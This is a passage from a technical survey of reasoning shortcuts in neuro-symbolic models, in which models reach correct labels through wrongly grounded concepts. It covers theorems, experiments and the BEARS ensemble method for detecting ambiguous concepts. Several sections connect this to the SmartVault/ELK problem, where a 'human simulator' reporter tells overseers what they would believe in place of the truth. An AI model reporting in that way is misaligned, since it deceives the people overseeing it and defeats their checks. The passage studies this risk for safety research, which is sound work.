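The count covers only groundings that give one definite report for each state, and real extractors can be less consistent. Suppose an extractor reports pedestrians in red coats as red lights and all other pedestrians correctly. If one pedestrian in ten wears a red coat, the extractor's *α* maps "pedestrian only" to a mixture of 10% "red light only" and 90% "pedestrian only". An extractor can also be undecided about a single image and give each of these two reports a probability of 0.5. Neither behavior causes the car to make a mistake.

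With the probabilistic inference layers described earlier, any mixture of fitting groundings also fits. Two definite groundings that fit therefore imply infinitely many mixed ones, although an extractor that treats its concepts as independent can't express all of them. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under the assumptions of the counting formula, every grounding that fits is a mixture of definite ones. The 27 traffic groundings are like the corners of a solid, with all the mixed groundings on its edges and faces or inside it. If the intended grounding is the only definite one that fits, it is the only solution.

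Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, prove a more general theorem for inference layers that meet a condition called extremality. In the version for fixed rules, if no definite shortcut exists, every predictor that reaches the highest possible likelihood has grounded its concepts as intended, so the grounding is identifiable.

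Extremality means that an inference layer does not reward indecision between combinations with different labels. Suppose an extractor is evenly split between reading two digits as 0 and 1 and reading them as 0 and 2. A probabilistic layer gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each, so the split lowers confidence in the correct sum. If a layer could turn that mixture into complete confidence in the correct sum, the extractor could keep its wrong reading without penalty, and removing all the definite shortcuts would not be enough. Layers based on probabilistic logic satisfy the condition, and so do some based on fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth.

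In the February 2025 preprint, the condition was only that a mixture do no better than the more confident of its two ingredients. When the rules give labels with certainty, that ingredient already has a probability of 1, so no mixture can do better and the condition excludes nothing. In the conference version, Bortolotti and colleagues require the mixture to do strictly worse.

The theorem applies only to perfect optima with unlimited data, so it does not give the concept error of a predictor whose labels are right 98% of the time, as is usual in practice.

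### How wrong the concepts can be when the labels are right

According to Marconato and colleagues, Yang and colleagues approached this problem in 2024 by asking whether a low label risk limits how high the concept risk can be. The label risk is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label, and the concept risk is the same average for the correct concepts.

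To measure how informative the labels are, Yang and colleagues count the concept combinations that each label rules out and average this number over the labels in the data. At the crossroads, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one, so the average is 2 if both labels are equally common. The maximum is 3, which would mean that every label left just one possible combination. They prove that if the average is below the maximum and the extractor can learn any function, there is an extractor with zero label risk and a concept risk that grows without limit.

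For example, suppose an image contains only a red light, and the extractor gives "pedestrian only" a probability of 0.999999 and "red light only" a probability of 0.000001. The car is certain to stop, so the label loss is zero, but the concept loss is about 13.8 and rises further as the probability of "red light only" approaches zero.

An unlimited risk seems so severe largely because the logarithm puts no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. If we count mistakes instead, and the four traffic states are equally common, the worst grounding that fits is wrong on three quarters of the images, because it must still get "neither" right. That is still a high error rate, but the theorem shows only that such an extractor exists, not that training is likely to produce one.

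In 2025, He and Li reached a related result by treating the possible groundings as solutions to a set of constraints. According to the overview, they showed that a task's concepts are learnable exactly when there is only one solution. When there are several, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions differ. The 27 solutions at the crossroads differ on every scene except the empty ones.

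Unintended groundings are easier to rule out when an input contains several objects of the same kind, such as the digits in a sum, and a single network reads each one separately. Wang and colleagues (2023) assume such a network for *k* objects. They also require the rule to give different labels to *k* copies of one value and *k* copies of any other, a property called *k*-unambiguity. Addition has this property, which is why the example 3 + 3 = 6 was enough to fix the reading of 3. If the network instead read both digits at once, it could use any of about 5 × 10⁷⁸ groundings, by the product formula, and still get every sum right.

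A rule that depends only on whether two bits are different does not have this property, since two 0s and two 1s give the same answer. A network can then get every label right while having every concept wrong, by reading each 0 as 1 and each 1 as 0.

For rules that have the property, Wang and colleagues prove that the share of misread objects is at most on the order of the *k*-th root of the share of wrong labels, as the label error goes to zero. The root arises because the examples most likely to expose a mistake are rare. Suppose the network misreads only the digit 3, which makes up a tenth of all digits. A sum of two 3s is certain to expose the mistake, but only one sum in a hundred has two 3s. Leaving aside constant factors, a label error of 1% therefore allows about 10% of objects to be misread when each example has two objects, and about 32% when it has four. The number of training examples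 needed for a given concept accuracy also rises steeply with *k*.

This guarantee needs repeated objects in the data, and the training set of 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 has none. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to the crossroads, because a red light and a pedestrian are different kinds of thing and we wouldn't expect a single reading function to work for both.

### Counting and certifying by machine

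Checking every remapping by hand soon becomes impossible. Two yes-or-no concepts give 256 possible remappings, three give about 17 million (8⁸), and four give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (16¹⁶).

A tool called countrss automatically counts the groundings that fit. As Marconato and colleagues explain, it represents each remapping as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each true concept value and a column for each reported one. It then expresses the counting condition as a logical formula whose solutions are the groundings that fit. Exact counting is too slow for most practical tasks, so countrss uses an approximate counter, ApproxMC, whose estimate has a high probability of falling within a chosen margin of the true number. Since the count doesn't require a trained model, designers can compare several versions of a task before choosing one.

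To keep the formula small enough to solve, countrss assumes disentanglement, which here means that each reported concept can depend on only one true concept. Of the 27 traffic groundings, only the intended one and the complete swap satisfy this. The grounding that reports every pedestrian as a red light does not, because its "red light" variable depends on both red lights and pedestrians. An engineer who got a count of 2 for the crossroads would therefore know about the swap but not about this grounding, which makes an ambulance ignore every pedestrian. The count would be reliable only if the network's architecture kept the concepts apart.

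Often the number of shortcuts matters less than whether there are any. Takemura and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure to check whether the intended grounding is the only one that satisfies a set of constraints. It uses answer set programming, in which a programmer specifies the conditions a solution must meet and a solver searches for solutions. The overview describes the procedure as sound, so if it certifies a task, the task as specified has no shortcuts.

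Takemura and colleagues also identify a simpler condition that every shortcut-free task must meet. Swapping two concept values in a fitting grounding must never produce another fitting grounding. The crossroads task fails this condition because the grounding still fits after "red light only" and "pedestrian only" are swapped.

A task can pass this test and still have shortcuts. Suppose a network reads two hands in a game of rock, paper, scissors and learns only from the result. If it exchanges rock and paper, it gets the winner wrong whenever those two meet. But if it reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, it still gets every result right, because each hand beats the same opponent. The opposite rotation also works, so the task has two shortcuts that exchanging only two values would not reveal.

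### When the model learns the rules as well

People who train a large network usually don't specify its concepts or the rules that connect those concepts to its output. Concept-based models are a small-scale version of this situation. Like a neuro-symbolic predictor, a concept-based model has a concept extractor and an inference layer, but it learns both from data.

Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate the added difficulty with pairs of handwritten digits labelled by whether their sum is odd. The training set contains pairs of two even digits, pairs of two odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one, but no pairs in the opposite order. A model can map odd digits to 1 and even digits to 0, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct label for every training pair, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which isn't a valid label.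 The model's concepts and rule are both wrong, but their errors cancel out on the training pairs.

The variables in these models start without names, so we can't expect the first one to mean "red light". Bortolotti and colleagues count a model as correct if its concepts match the true ones after reordering the variables and renaming their values, and its learned rule matches the true rule after the same changes. A perfectly accurate model that doesn't meet this standard has a joint reasoning shortcut.

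The traffic swap is harmless in a model whose variables have no names, because comparing the variables with labelled images will show which is which. The danger in the ambulance came from trusting names that people had assigned in advance. Renaming does not help with a grounding that reports every pedestrian as a red light, because its extractor no longer distinguishes the two.

There are many more joint shortcuts than ordinary ones. Suppose the car learns its own traffic rule as well as its two concepts, and training covers all four states. Four possible rules assign "go" to just one of the four reported combinations, and each fits 27 groundings, giving 108 rule-grounding pairs. Six rules assign "go" to two combinations and fit 2 × 2³ = 16 groundings each, giving 96 pairs. Four rules assign "go" to three combinations and fit 3 groundings each, giving 12 pairs. Of these 216 pairs, 8 are correct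 up to reordering and renaming, which leaves 208 joint shortcuts, compared with 26 ordinary shortcuts when people supply the rule. For a version of the odd-or-even task that uses only small digits, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones.

The identifiability theorem also applies in this setting. If there are no definite joint shortcuts and the inference layer satisfies extremality, every model with the highest possible likelihood has the intended concepts and rules, up to reordering and renaming. Ordinary addition of two digits meets the condition when the network reads each digit separately. In that task, a concept-based model given only the sums as labels had F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false detections, of 0.99 out of 1 for its concepts and 1.00 for its learned rule.

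The same kind of model did much worse on the odd-or-even task with the missing pairs. Its labels scored 0.99 on pairs like those in training and 0.01 on pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Supplying the correct value of every digit during training raised the second score only to 0.40, because the model could still learn a rule that worked only for the training pairs. This suggests that checking a large network's concepts alone may not be enough to make it reliable, since it may represent the right things and still combine them in a way that fails in unfamiliar cases.

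### When nobody can list the concepts

Even the joint count assumes that the true and learned concepts come from the same finite set of values. The case where the two sets differ matters most for ELK. Marconato and colleagues describe it as unexplored and expect it to have more shortcuts.

In the SmartVault, an investigator couldn't write down the sum. Its terms depend on the possible states of the vault, and nobody has a complete list of the ways to tamper with it. They also depend on the support, but people who are fooled by a scene when they label it won't know that it belongs to a different state. The condition inside the sum uses *β*, which here is human judgment. The four-state vault avoids these problems only because it stipulates the states, the support and *β*.

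Even with incomplete knowledge, we can show that a task is ambiguous by finding one alternative grounding that fits all the data. The human simulator is such an alternative in the vault example. Showing that a task is unambiguous is harder, because it means excluding every alternative, including those that involve concepts nobody has thought of. A tool can certify that a task is unambiguous only for the concepts on its list.

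The choice of concepts affects the count even when the street, the photographs and the correct actions stay the same. Bortolotti and colleagues note that several vocabularies may suit the same task, and that finer ones can increase the number of joint shortcuts. The same is true of ordinary shortcuts. Suppose we add "green light" to the two traffic concepts, treat it as independent of the others, and leave the rule unchanged. Six of the eight resulting states then lead to "stop" and two to "go". With full support, the number of groundings that fit rises from 27 to 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624.

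With two concepts, 15 of the 27 groundings (56%) would send the ambulance at a pedestrian in some state. Adding the green light raises that share to 80% and lowers the share that always acts correctly from 15% to about 2%. But adding a word to the designer's list can't by itself make an ambulance more dangerous, so these percentages shouldn't be read as probabilities of an accident. That reading would require training to be equally likely to produce every grounding, and there is no reason to expect that.

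## Which grounding training selects

To find out which groundings training produces, researchers train neuro-symbolic predictors on tasks whose true concepts they know and compare those concepts with the extractors' outputs. Most experiments before 2025 used small networks trained from scratch. Later work extended them to models that learn their own rules and to large pretrained models, and found that these can also reach correct answers using the wrong concepts.

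### Digits and dashcams

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues began with a task that ruled out missing data and misread images as explanations for a mistake. The label was whether the number of ones among three bits is odd or even. Training covered all eight combinations, and the extractor received the bits themselves rather than pictures of them. The team tested three kinds of predictor: DeepProbLog, which has a probabilistic inference layer of the kind described earlier; Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic; and the Semantic Loss, which penalizes a network for breaking the rules. They trained from different random starting points until they had 30 models of each kind that fit the labels almost perfectly, and every one of these models had learned a shortcut.

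A random choice would have given the same result, since 65,536 groundings fit this task and only one is intended. Results from adding two handwritten digits are more informative. When one network read both digits together, all the Logic Tensor Networks learned shortcuts, as did 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models and 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models. The remaining Semantic Loss models, about one in six, found the intended grounding, which a random choice among some 5 × 10⁷⁸ candidates would almost never do. Training seems to make the intended grounding more likely than chance here, but not likely enough to rely on.

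The shortcuts disappeared from both tasks when the team made each reported concept depend on only one true concept. This worked because a single network that reads each bit separately can go wrong only by reversing every bit or by giving the same report for 0 and 1, and both mistakes produce wrong labels.

Reading each digit separately was not enough for models to learn the intended digits when the training data left out most combinations. One version of the addition task trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The Semantic Loss models had an average F1 score of 0.99 for the sums and 0.002 for the digits. The Logic Tensor Networks scored 0.98 and 0.003, and DeepProbLog scored 0.85 and 0.001. Random guessing would have scored about 0.1 for the digits.

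A smaller example shows how a model can get every sum right and still read digits less accurately than by guessing. Suppose one network reads each digit separately, and the even digits occur only in the sums 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. If the network reads 4 as 5, it must read 6 as 5 to get the second sum right, and then 0 as 1 to get the first right. It must also read 8 as 7 for the fourth sum, and then 2 as 3 for the third. The network can read 4 as anything from 4 to 9, so six groundings fit these sums. One is correct, and the other five misread every even digit.

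On the real dashcam images of BDD-OIA, which come with 21 concepts, DeepProbLog scored 0.71 for actions and 0.39 for concepts. An extractor trained on concept labels alone and then frozen scored much higher for concepts, at 0.60, but lower for actions, at 0.65. A developer who compared the two on actions would have chosen the one with the worse concepts. Some of DeepProbLog's concept errors may be ordinary recognition failures rather than shortcuts, since its action score was also far from perfect. But the supervised extractor's concept score shows that the concepts were recognizable more often than DeepProbLog recognized them.

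### Using the concepts in another task

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo et al., 2023) studies predictors that learn several tasks in sequence. One sequence has five tasks, each of which introduces two new colors and two new shapes. Each image shows two objects, and the model has to decide whether they share a color, a shape, both or neither.

If the first task has gray and red objects and the second has green and blue ones, an extractor may learn gray and red correctly, then report green objects as gray and blue objects as red. Its answers on both tasks are still right, because neither task compares a gray object with a green one. Replaying old examples during the second task doesn't prevent this, because the old answers stay right.

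Without concept labels, a DeepProbLog model trained in this way was right about 25% of the time on new combinations of familiar objects. With four possible answers, that is no better than guessing if the answers are equally common. In a similar experiment with even digits followed by odd ones, accuracy was about 10%.

Labelling the concepts in 10% of each task's examples did not solve the problem either. The model learned good concepts for one task, then lost them while learning the next. It kept them only when training also kept its concept predictions close to its earlier ones, and then labels for about 1% of the examples were enough. An engineer who checked the concepts after the first task would have found nothing wrong with them. This seems important for any system that developers keep training after they inspect it.

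Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) turned the ambulance example into an experiment in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. They generated artificial traffic scenes, trained five kinds of model under the ordinary traffic rules, and tested them under rules that let the vehicle cross a red light in an emergency. The table gives the models' average F1 scores.

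| Model | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept-based model with some concept labels | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

CLIP is a model pretrained to match images with captions. Neither CLIP nor the plain network outputs concepts, so the team estimated them with TCAV, a method for finding directions in a network's internal activity that are associated with a given concept.

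All five models did worse under the emergency rules, but their concept scores did not reliably predict how much worse. The CLIP network had the lowest concept score and the best emergency score, though the team warn that TCAV can add noise, so the concept score may understate the quality of CLIP's concepts. The concept-based model had the best concept score and the worst emergency score, but it was also worst under the ordinary rules. The team think its simple final layer could not represent the traffic rules well.

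### Concept collapse

An extractor that confuses concepts can either exchange them or merge them. Bortolotti and colleagues measure merging by concept collapse, which is

1 − *p*/*m*

where *m* is the number of concept values that could appear and *p* is the number that the extractor ever reports. At the crossroads there are four combinations. An extractor that reports "both" whenever there is any reason to stop uses two of them, so its collapse is 0.5. The complete swap uses all four and has a collapse of 0, although it is the grounding that drove the ambulance at a pedestrian in the first example. Low collapse is therefore no evidence that the concepts are right.

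We should expect some collapse even without simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions when more complicated ones fit equally well. Of the 27 traffic groundings, 6 have no collapse, 18 have a collapse of 0.25 and 3 have a collapse of 0.5, so choosing one at random would give a collapse of 0.22 on average. High collapse is nevertheless often taken as a sign of simplicity bias.

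The same comparison helps with the concept-based models that Bortolotti and colleagues tested in 2025. One task was to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, which requires knowing only whether each digit is odd or even. DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, reached 99% of a perfect label score with a collapse of 0.36. Choosing at random among the readings that fit gives an average collapse of 0.33, so this result gives no reason to suspect a preference for simplicity.

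Of the five models that learned the rule as well, three had more collapse. A concept-bottleneck model averaged 0.66, and two others averaged 0.80. A collapse of 0.80 means that the extractor reports only two of the ten digits, the fewest that can still separate odd from even. The remaining two models had less collapse. One with several concept extractors averaged 0.22, and the other averaged 0.01, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to its probably more flexible final layer. In ordinary addition, where merging two digits would give wrong sums, the collapse was 0.01 for every model. Bortolotti and colleagues interpret this pattern as a strong hint of simplicity bias.

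The number of compatible rules explains part of the high collapse. We can treat a learned rule as a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of reported digits. If an extractor reports only a few digits, most entries are never used and can take any value, so many more complete rules are compatible with that extractor. If every fitting combination of extractor and table were equally likely, the average collapse would be about 0.68, close to the concept-bottleneck model's 0.66. However, only about 8% of these combinations use just two digits, and the two models with a collapse of 0.80 varied by only 0.01 between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain their collapse.

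A calculation for a single traffic image shows how training itself might cause merging. Suppose the image contains a red light but no pedestrian, and an untrained extractor gives each concept a probability of 0.5. The probability of "stop" is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Raising either concept's probability makes "stop" more likely, so gradient descent raises both. If it adjusts the two scores independently, both concepts have a probability of 0.9 when "stop" reaches 0.99, even though there is no pedestrian. If the pedestrian starts at 0.6 and the red light at 0.4, they end at about 0.95 and 0.81.

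The same happens when there is only a pedestrian, so training moves towards the grounding that reports "both" for every reason to stop. A real network uses the same weights for all images, which can change the outcome. Still, Marconato and colleagues saw something similar on the dashcam images, where the extractor mapped all the true concept combinations for some actions to the same one.

An extractor that treats its concepts as independent also cannot represent uncertainty about which of two concepts is present while ruling out that both are absent. Giving each a probability of 0.5 leaves a 0.25 chance that both are absent, and therefore a 0.25 chance of "go", which training penalizes. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), such a model commits to one of the tied groundings without evidence for preferring it. More training does not correct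 the choice, because the label loss is already as low as it can be. Standard gradient-based training has no mechanism for escaping that grounding, according to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026).

The human simulator gives the same answer in all three vault states where the camera shows a diamond, but this doesn't mean simplicity bias would favor it. "Diamond" and "diamond or tampering" both sort the four states into "yes" and "no", so neither has more collapse than the other. Which is simpler depends on how the predictor represents the vault, and we can't learn that from the experiments with digits.

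### Do different learners find the same concepts?

Some researchers are more optimistic because they think the world itself favors certain concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell develop this idea in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain it with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's.

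Their answer uses two conditions. A hidden variable satisfies mediation if, once we know the variable, the observations provide no further information about one another. It satisfies redundancy if we can still work it out after losing any one observation. They call a variable a natural latent if it satisfies both conditions. For example, suppose two people each record a long series of tosses of the same biased coin. Either record is enough to estimate the bias accurately, and once we know the bias, neither record helps us predict the other.

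For two observations, the proof is short. Suppose Alice's variable satisfies mediation and Bob's satisfies redundancy. Bob's variable can then be computed from either observation alone. But the two observations are independent once we know Alice's variable, so Bob's variable must then be independent of itself. This is possible only if Bob's variable is constant once Alice's is known, which means that Alice's variable determines Bob's. If both variables satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, and the agents can translate between them. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which the conditions hold only approximately, as they would in practice.

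If everyday concepts such as "tree" or "pedestrian" are close to natural latents, an AI that predicts the world well should have counterparts of them. Wentworth and Lorell find support for this in how children learn words. A child can learn a word from a few examples, which would be far too few if the child had to choose among all possible ways of grouping objects.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, argues that neural networks trained with different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of its arguments, that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, resembles the counting argument for shortcuts. Huh and colleagues measured agreement between networks by checking whether they represent the same items as close neighbors. Better language models agreed more closely with vision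 models, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference.

The shortcut experiments don't refute either view. The traffic extractor is trained only to get the action right, so it never has to predict what the street will look like, and the natural latent theorem doesn't apply to it. A large predictor such as the one in the SmartVault has to predict its observations, so it is closer to the case Wentworth and Lorell have in mind.

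However, different models can agree with one another and still disagree with people. In the odd-or-even task, two kinds of model consistently reduced ten digits to two values. An investigator who compared only these models would have seen them agree closely on a concept, but that concept was whether a digit is odd rather than which digit it is.

A natural latent can also be the wrong concept. Suppose two cameras watch the vault and any tampering makes both of them show a diamond. The variable "the cameras show a diamond" satisfies redundancy, because we can read it from either view, and mediation, because once we know it, seeing one view doesn't help us predict the other. "The diamond is present" fails redundancy, because nobody can work it out from views that a thief may have faked. So the theorem guarantees a translation for the concept the human simulator uses, but not for the one we want.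 If the vault also had two floor scales that the thief could not affect, the presence of the diamond and what the cameras show would together form a natural latent.

The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, whereas the predictor can forecast things in the vault that people can't.

Christiano and colleagues avoid relying on convergence because they don't count a training strategy as a solution if they can find any plausible case in which it would produce the wrong reporter, even one that may never occur. A predictor with concepts unlike ours is such a case. Wentworth and Lorell's view might well describe most real networks, but a guarantee requires a method that also works for networks it doesn't describe.

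### Pretrained networks

Foundation models, which developers train on large, varied datasets before adapting them to particular tasks, provide a partial test of the optimistic view. There is good reason to expect them to have fewer shortcuts. A network that has to match millions of photographs with their captions probably needs to separate colors from shapes, and pedestrians from traffic lights. Its pretraining resembles training on both concept labels and many different tasks, each of which rules out wrong groundings.

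The early evidence was mixed. CLIP lost the least in the 2024 ambulance experiment, but it did not remove the problem in the other two tasks that Bortolotti and colleagues tested. On patterns of colored shapes, the network that used CLIP scored 0.99 for its labels and 0.32 for its concepts. On even and odd digits, it scored 0.62 for labels and 0.04 for concepts. The concept scores again depend on TCAV. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) compared remedies on the colored-shapes task. Pretraining the extractor and keeping its concepts separate was generally the second-best remedy, behind their own method of comparing inputs with labelled examples.

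A foundation model can also label the concepts in place of a person. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested this with concept-based models on three image datasets. The labels from vision-language models, which process both images and text, sometimes differed considerably from those of experts, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. The trained models often still gave correct answers using poor concepts. Debole and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that wrongly detects a necktie in a photograph and uses it to decide, correctly, that the person is a man.

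In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) ran a more direct test with a pretrained 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. One task was to say whether an image contains an odd number of handwritten ones. They trained the model on the final answers for images with three digits, then tested it on images with more digits and the same rule. Its accuracy fell from 99.8% with three digits to 47% with five and 52% with seven, about the level of guessing. On another task, which asked whether all objects of the same shape have the same color, accuracy fell from almost 100% with three objects to 58% with seven. Pretraining had not stopped the model from learning something that worked only on images like those in training.

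Chen and colleagues got better results when, instead of training the model on answers, they asked it to name the digits or shapes in the image and let a separate program apply the rule. This gave the right answer 60% of the time with seven digits and 92% of the time with seven colored shapes. A model used this way can't learn a shortcut from the labels because it never sees them. It can still fail to recognize objects, but that is a more ordinary problem that better models may solve. A model with 32 billion parameters was better at recognition than one with 3 billion on all three of their tasks, but it was no better at the odd-or-even question when it had to do the whole task itself.

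Even in this arrangement, the model could misread an image and still answer correctly. On images with seven colored shapes, its final answers were 92% accurate, but its concept accuracy was only 62%. The rule depends only on whether shapes of the same kind match in color, so a misreading often doesn't change the answer.

These models are small by current standards, and the tasks are simple, so the figures probably understate what the strongest models can recognize. They also don't show whether a foundation model can have a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense. The definition requires an extractor and a separate inference layer, and nobody has yet extended the theory to models that lack this separation.

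Better recognition would solve only part of the problem for the vault. A model can learn from captions to connect the word "diamond" with diamonds because caption writers can usually see what is in the picture. But a caption records what its writer believed, and someone who photographed a convincing fake would also have called it a diamond.

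## Detecting ambiguous concepts by disagreement between models

An engineer who has only task labels can train a model that makes no mistakes and still not know which concepts it has learned. Training several models gives more information without requiring any concept labels. If all the models fit the task labels, but one classifies a scene as "red light" and another classifies it as "pedestrian", then the task labels do not determine which of these concepts a model learns.

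Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues developed this idea into a method called bears in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). The method aims for shortcut awareness, which means that a model should be confident about the concepts that its training settled and unsure about those it left ambiguous, while still getting the labels right. Awareness does not remove any shortcuts, as Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview, but it lets people see which concepts to distrust.

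### How bears builds its ensemble

Instead of one concept extractor, bears trains an ensemble of them, one after another, with the same labels and rules. The first member learns in the usual way. Each later member, number *t*, is rewarded for three things, and training maximizes their sum:

log *p_t*(*y* | *x*) + *γ*₁ · KL(*p_t*(*C* | *x*) ‖ *p̄*(*C* | *x*)) + *γ*₂ · H(*p_t*(*C* | *x*))

The first term is the usual reward for the correct label. The second pushes the members apart using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new member's distribution over concept combinations differs from *p̄*, the average for all members so far, including the new one. The third is the entropy of the new member's distribution, which measures how spread out it is. The weights *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ control how much the last two terms count.

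Suppose two members are given a crossroads image with only a red light, and the first, which has learned the intended grounding, predicts "red light only". If the second predicts the same, it matches their average and its KL term is 0. If it predicts "pedestrian only", the average gives each prediction a probability of 0.5, and the term is log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two members. Both predictions lead to "stop", so they fit the label equally well.

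The complete swap scores 0.69 on scenes with only a red light or only a pedestrian, but zero on scenes with both. A rotation, in which the second member classifies a red light as a pedestrian, a pedestrian as both, and both as a red light, scores 0.69 on all three kinds of scene. Adding a third member that rotates the other way raises the score to log 3, about 1.10, on each. Together, the three members give every "stop" scene a probability of 1/3 for each classification that the label allows, the greatest uncertainty possible without label errors. So three well-chosen members can do as well here as all 27 groundings that fit. Marconato and colleagues prove that an ensemble never needs more members than there are fitting groundings, and they expect far fewer to be enough in most cases.

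After training, bears averages the members' probabilities for each whole combination of concepts and applies the rule to the average. If every member gives "stop" a probability of 1, the ensemble's probability for "stop" is also 1. The last step is to calculate the entropy of each concept, which is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) for a concept with probability *p*. The entropy is 0 when the ensemble is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is 0.5.

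### Averaging the intended grounding with the swap

The table shows the result for an ensemble with only two members, the intended grounding and the complete swap.

| In the scene | Intended grounding reports | Swapped grounding reports | Average probability of a red light | Average probability of a pedestrian | Entropy of each concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
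| red light only | red light only | pedestrian only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian only | red light only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| both | both | both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The car still stops in the last three scenes. The ensemble cannot determine whether a red light or a pedestrian is ahead of the ambulance, but the ambulance's designers can now see that the ensemble is uncertain. They could make the ambulance stop whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 1%. It would then avoid driving at anyone, but would also wait at red lights it was allowed to pass.

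The certainty in the last row is misleading because the ensemble omits other groundings that fit the labels but map "both" to "red light only" or "pedestrian only". An ensemble of the intended grounding and the two rotations gives each concept a probability of 2/3 in all three "stop" scenes, which is an entropy of 0.92 bits. Low entropy can therefore mean either that the labels determine a concept or that the ensemble is too small to reveal the ambiguity.

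### What the tests found

One test used sums of the digits 0 to 4, with only four sums in the training data: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine how a network must read 0 and 1. The other two let it read 2 as 2, 3 or 4, and each choice determines how it must read 3 and 4, so three groundings fit the training data.

Marconato and colleagues measured overconfidence by expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. DeepProbLog's concept predictions scored 0.69 alone, 0.64 with a standard ensemble that didn't push the members' concepts apart, and 0.37 with bears. Bears also reduced the error from 0.71 to 0.38 for the Semantic Loss and from 0.70 to 0.36 for Logic Tensor Networks. On sums that were not in the training data,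 it reduced the error of all three from almost 0.9 to between 0.32 and 0.38.

The original models' label confidence did not reveal the problem, since their calibration error for labels was only 0.01 or 0.02. With bears, DeepProbLog's label calibration error rose to 0.09, a small loss of calibration.

The ensemble's entropy was high for every reported digit except 0. Flagging 1 was probably right, because one of the shortcuts labels images of 3 as 1. The training sums settle how to label images of a 1, so these are all labelled correctly, but a reported "1" may still come from an image of a 3. People who use a concept usually see only the report, so they need to know how far they can trust it.

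On the dashcam images of BDD-OIA, the average calibration error for individual concepts fell from 0.84 to 0.58, which is still high. With the concepts grouped by the actions they affect, the error fell from 0.75 to 0.14 for going forward or stopping, from 0.79 to 0.10 for turning right, and from 0.59 to 0.02 for turning left. Some of this improvement may have come from members being less confident overall, because the weight on each member's own entropy was 1 and the weight on differing from the other members was only 0.1. The digit experiments used an entropy weight of 0, so they are better evidence that disagreement itself helps.

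The digit ensembles had 5 members and the dashcam ensemble had 20. Training the fifth member of a DeepProbLog ensemble took almost seven times as long per batch of images as training an ordinary DeepProbLog model, and the total training time rises with each member added. The weights also need careful tuning, because members tend to learn the same shortcut if the weights are too low and may differ but fit the labels badly if they are too high.

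### Why an extractor with independent concepts cannot be aware

Training a single extractor to give the averaged probabilities directly would take less compute. Most neuro-symbolic predictors can't do this because they treat concepts as independent once the image is known. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that this assumption biases training towards overconfident predictions.

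For a scene with only a red light, the two-member ensemble gives "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of 0.5 each. An independent extractor that matches the 0.5 for each concept produces the 0.25 chance of "go" described earlier. If an independent extractor gives a red light probability *a* and a pedestrian probability *b*, the probability of "go" is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is zero only if *a* or *b* is 1. An independent extractor that never makes the car go by mistake must therefore be certain of at least one concept, even when it has no basis for choosing which.

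A theorem in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this. The confusion set of a true state contains all the reports that a given collection of groundings produces for that state. An implicant is a partial description that guarantees the label, such as "there is a red light", which guarantees "stop" whether or not there is a pedestrian. The theorem is that an independent extractor can give some weight to every grounding in the collection only if each state's confusion set consists of exactly the combinations that match some implicant.

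"There is a red light" matches "red light only" and "both", and an independent extractor can divide its probability between those two by giving the red light a probability of 1 and the pedestrian a probability between 0 and 1. But no implicant matches just "red light only" and "pedestrian only", and none matches all three "stop" combinations. The extractor therefore can't represent the average with the swap or the average of the three members. In a second theorem, the condition for representing every possible weighting of the groundings is that each confusion set contains either one combination or two that differ in a single concept.

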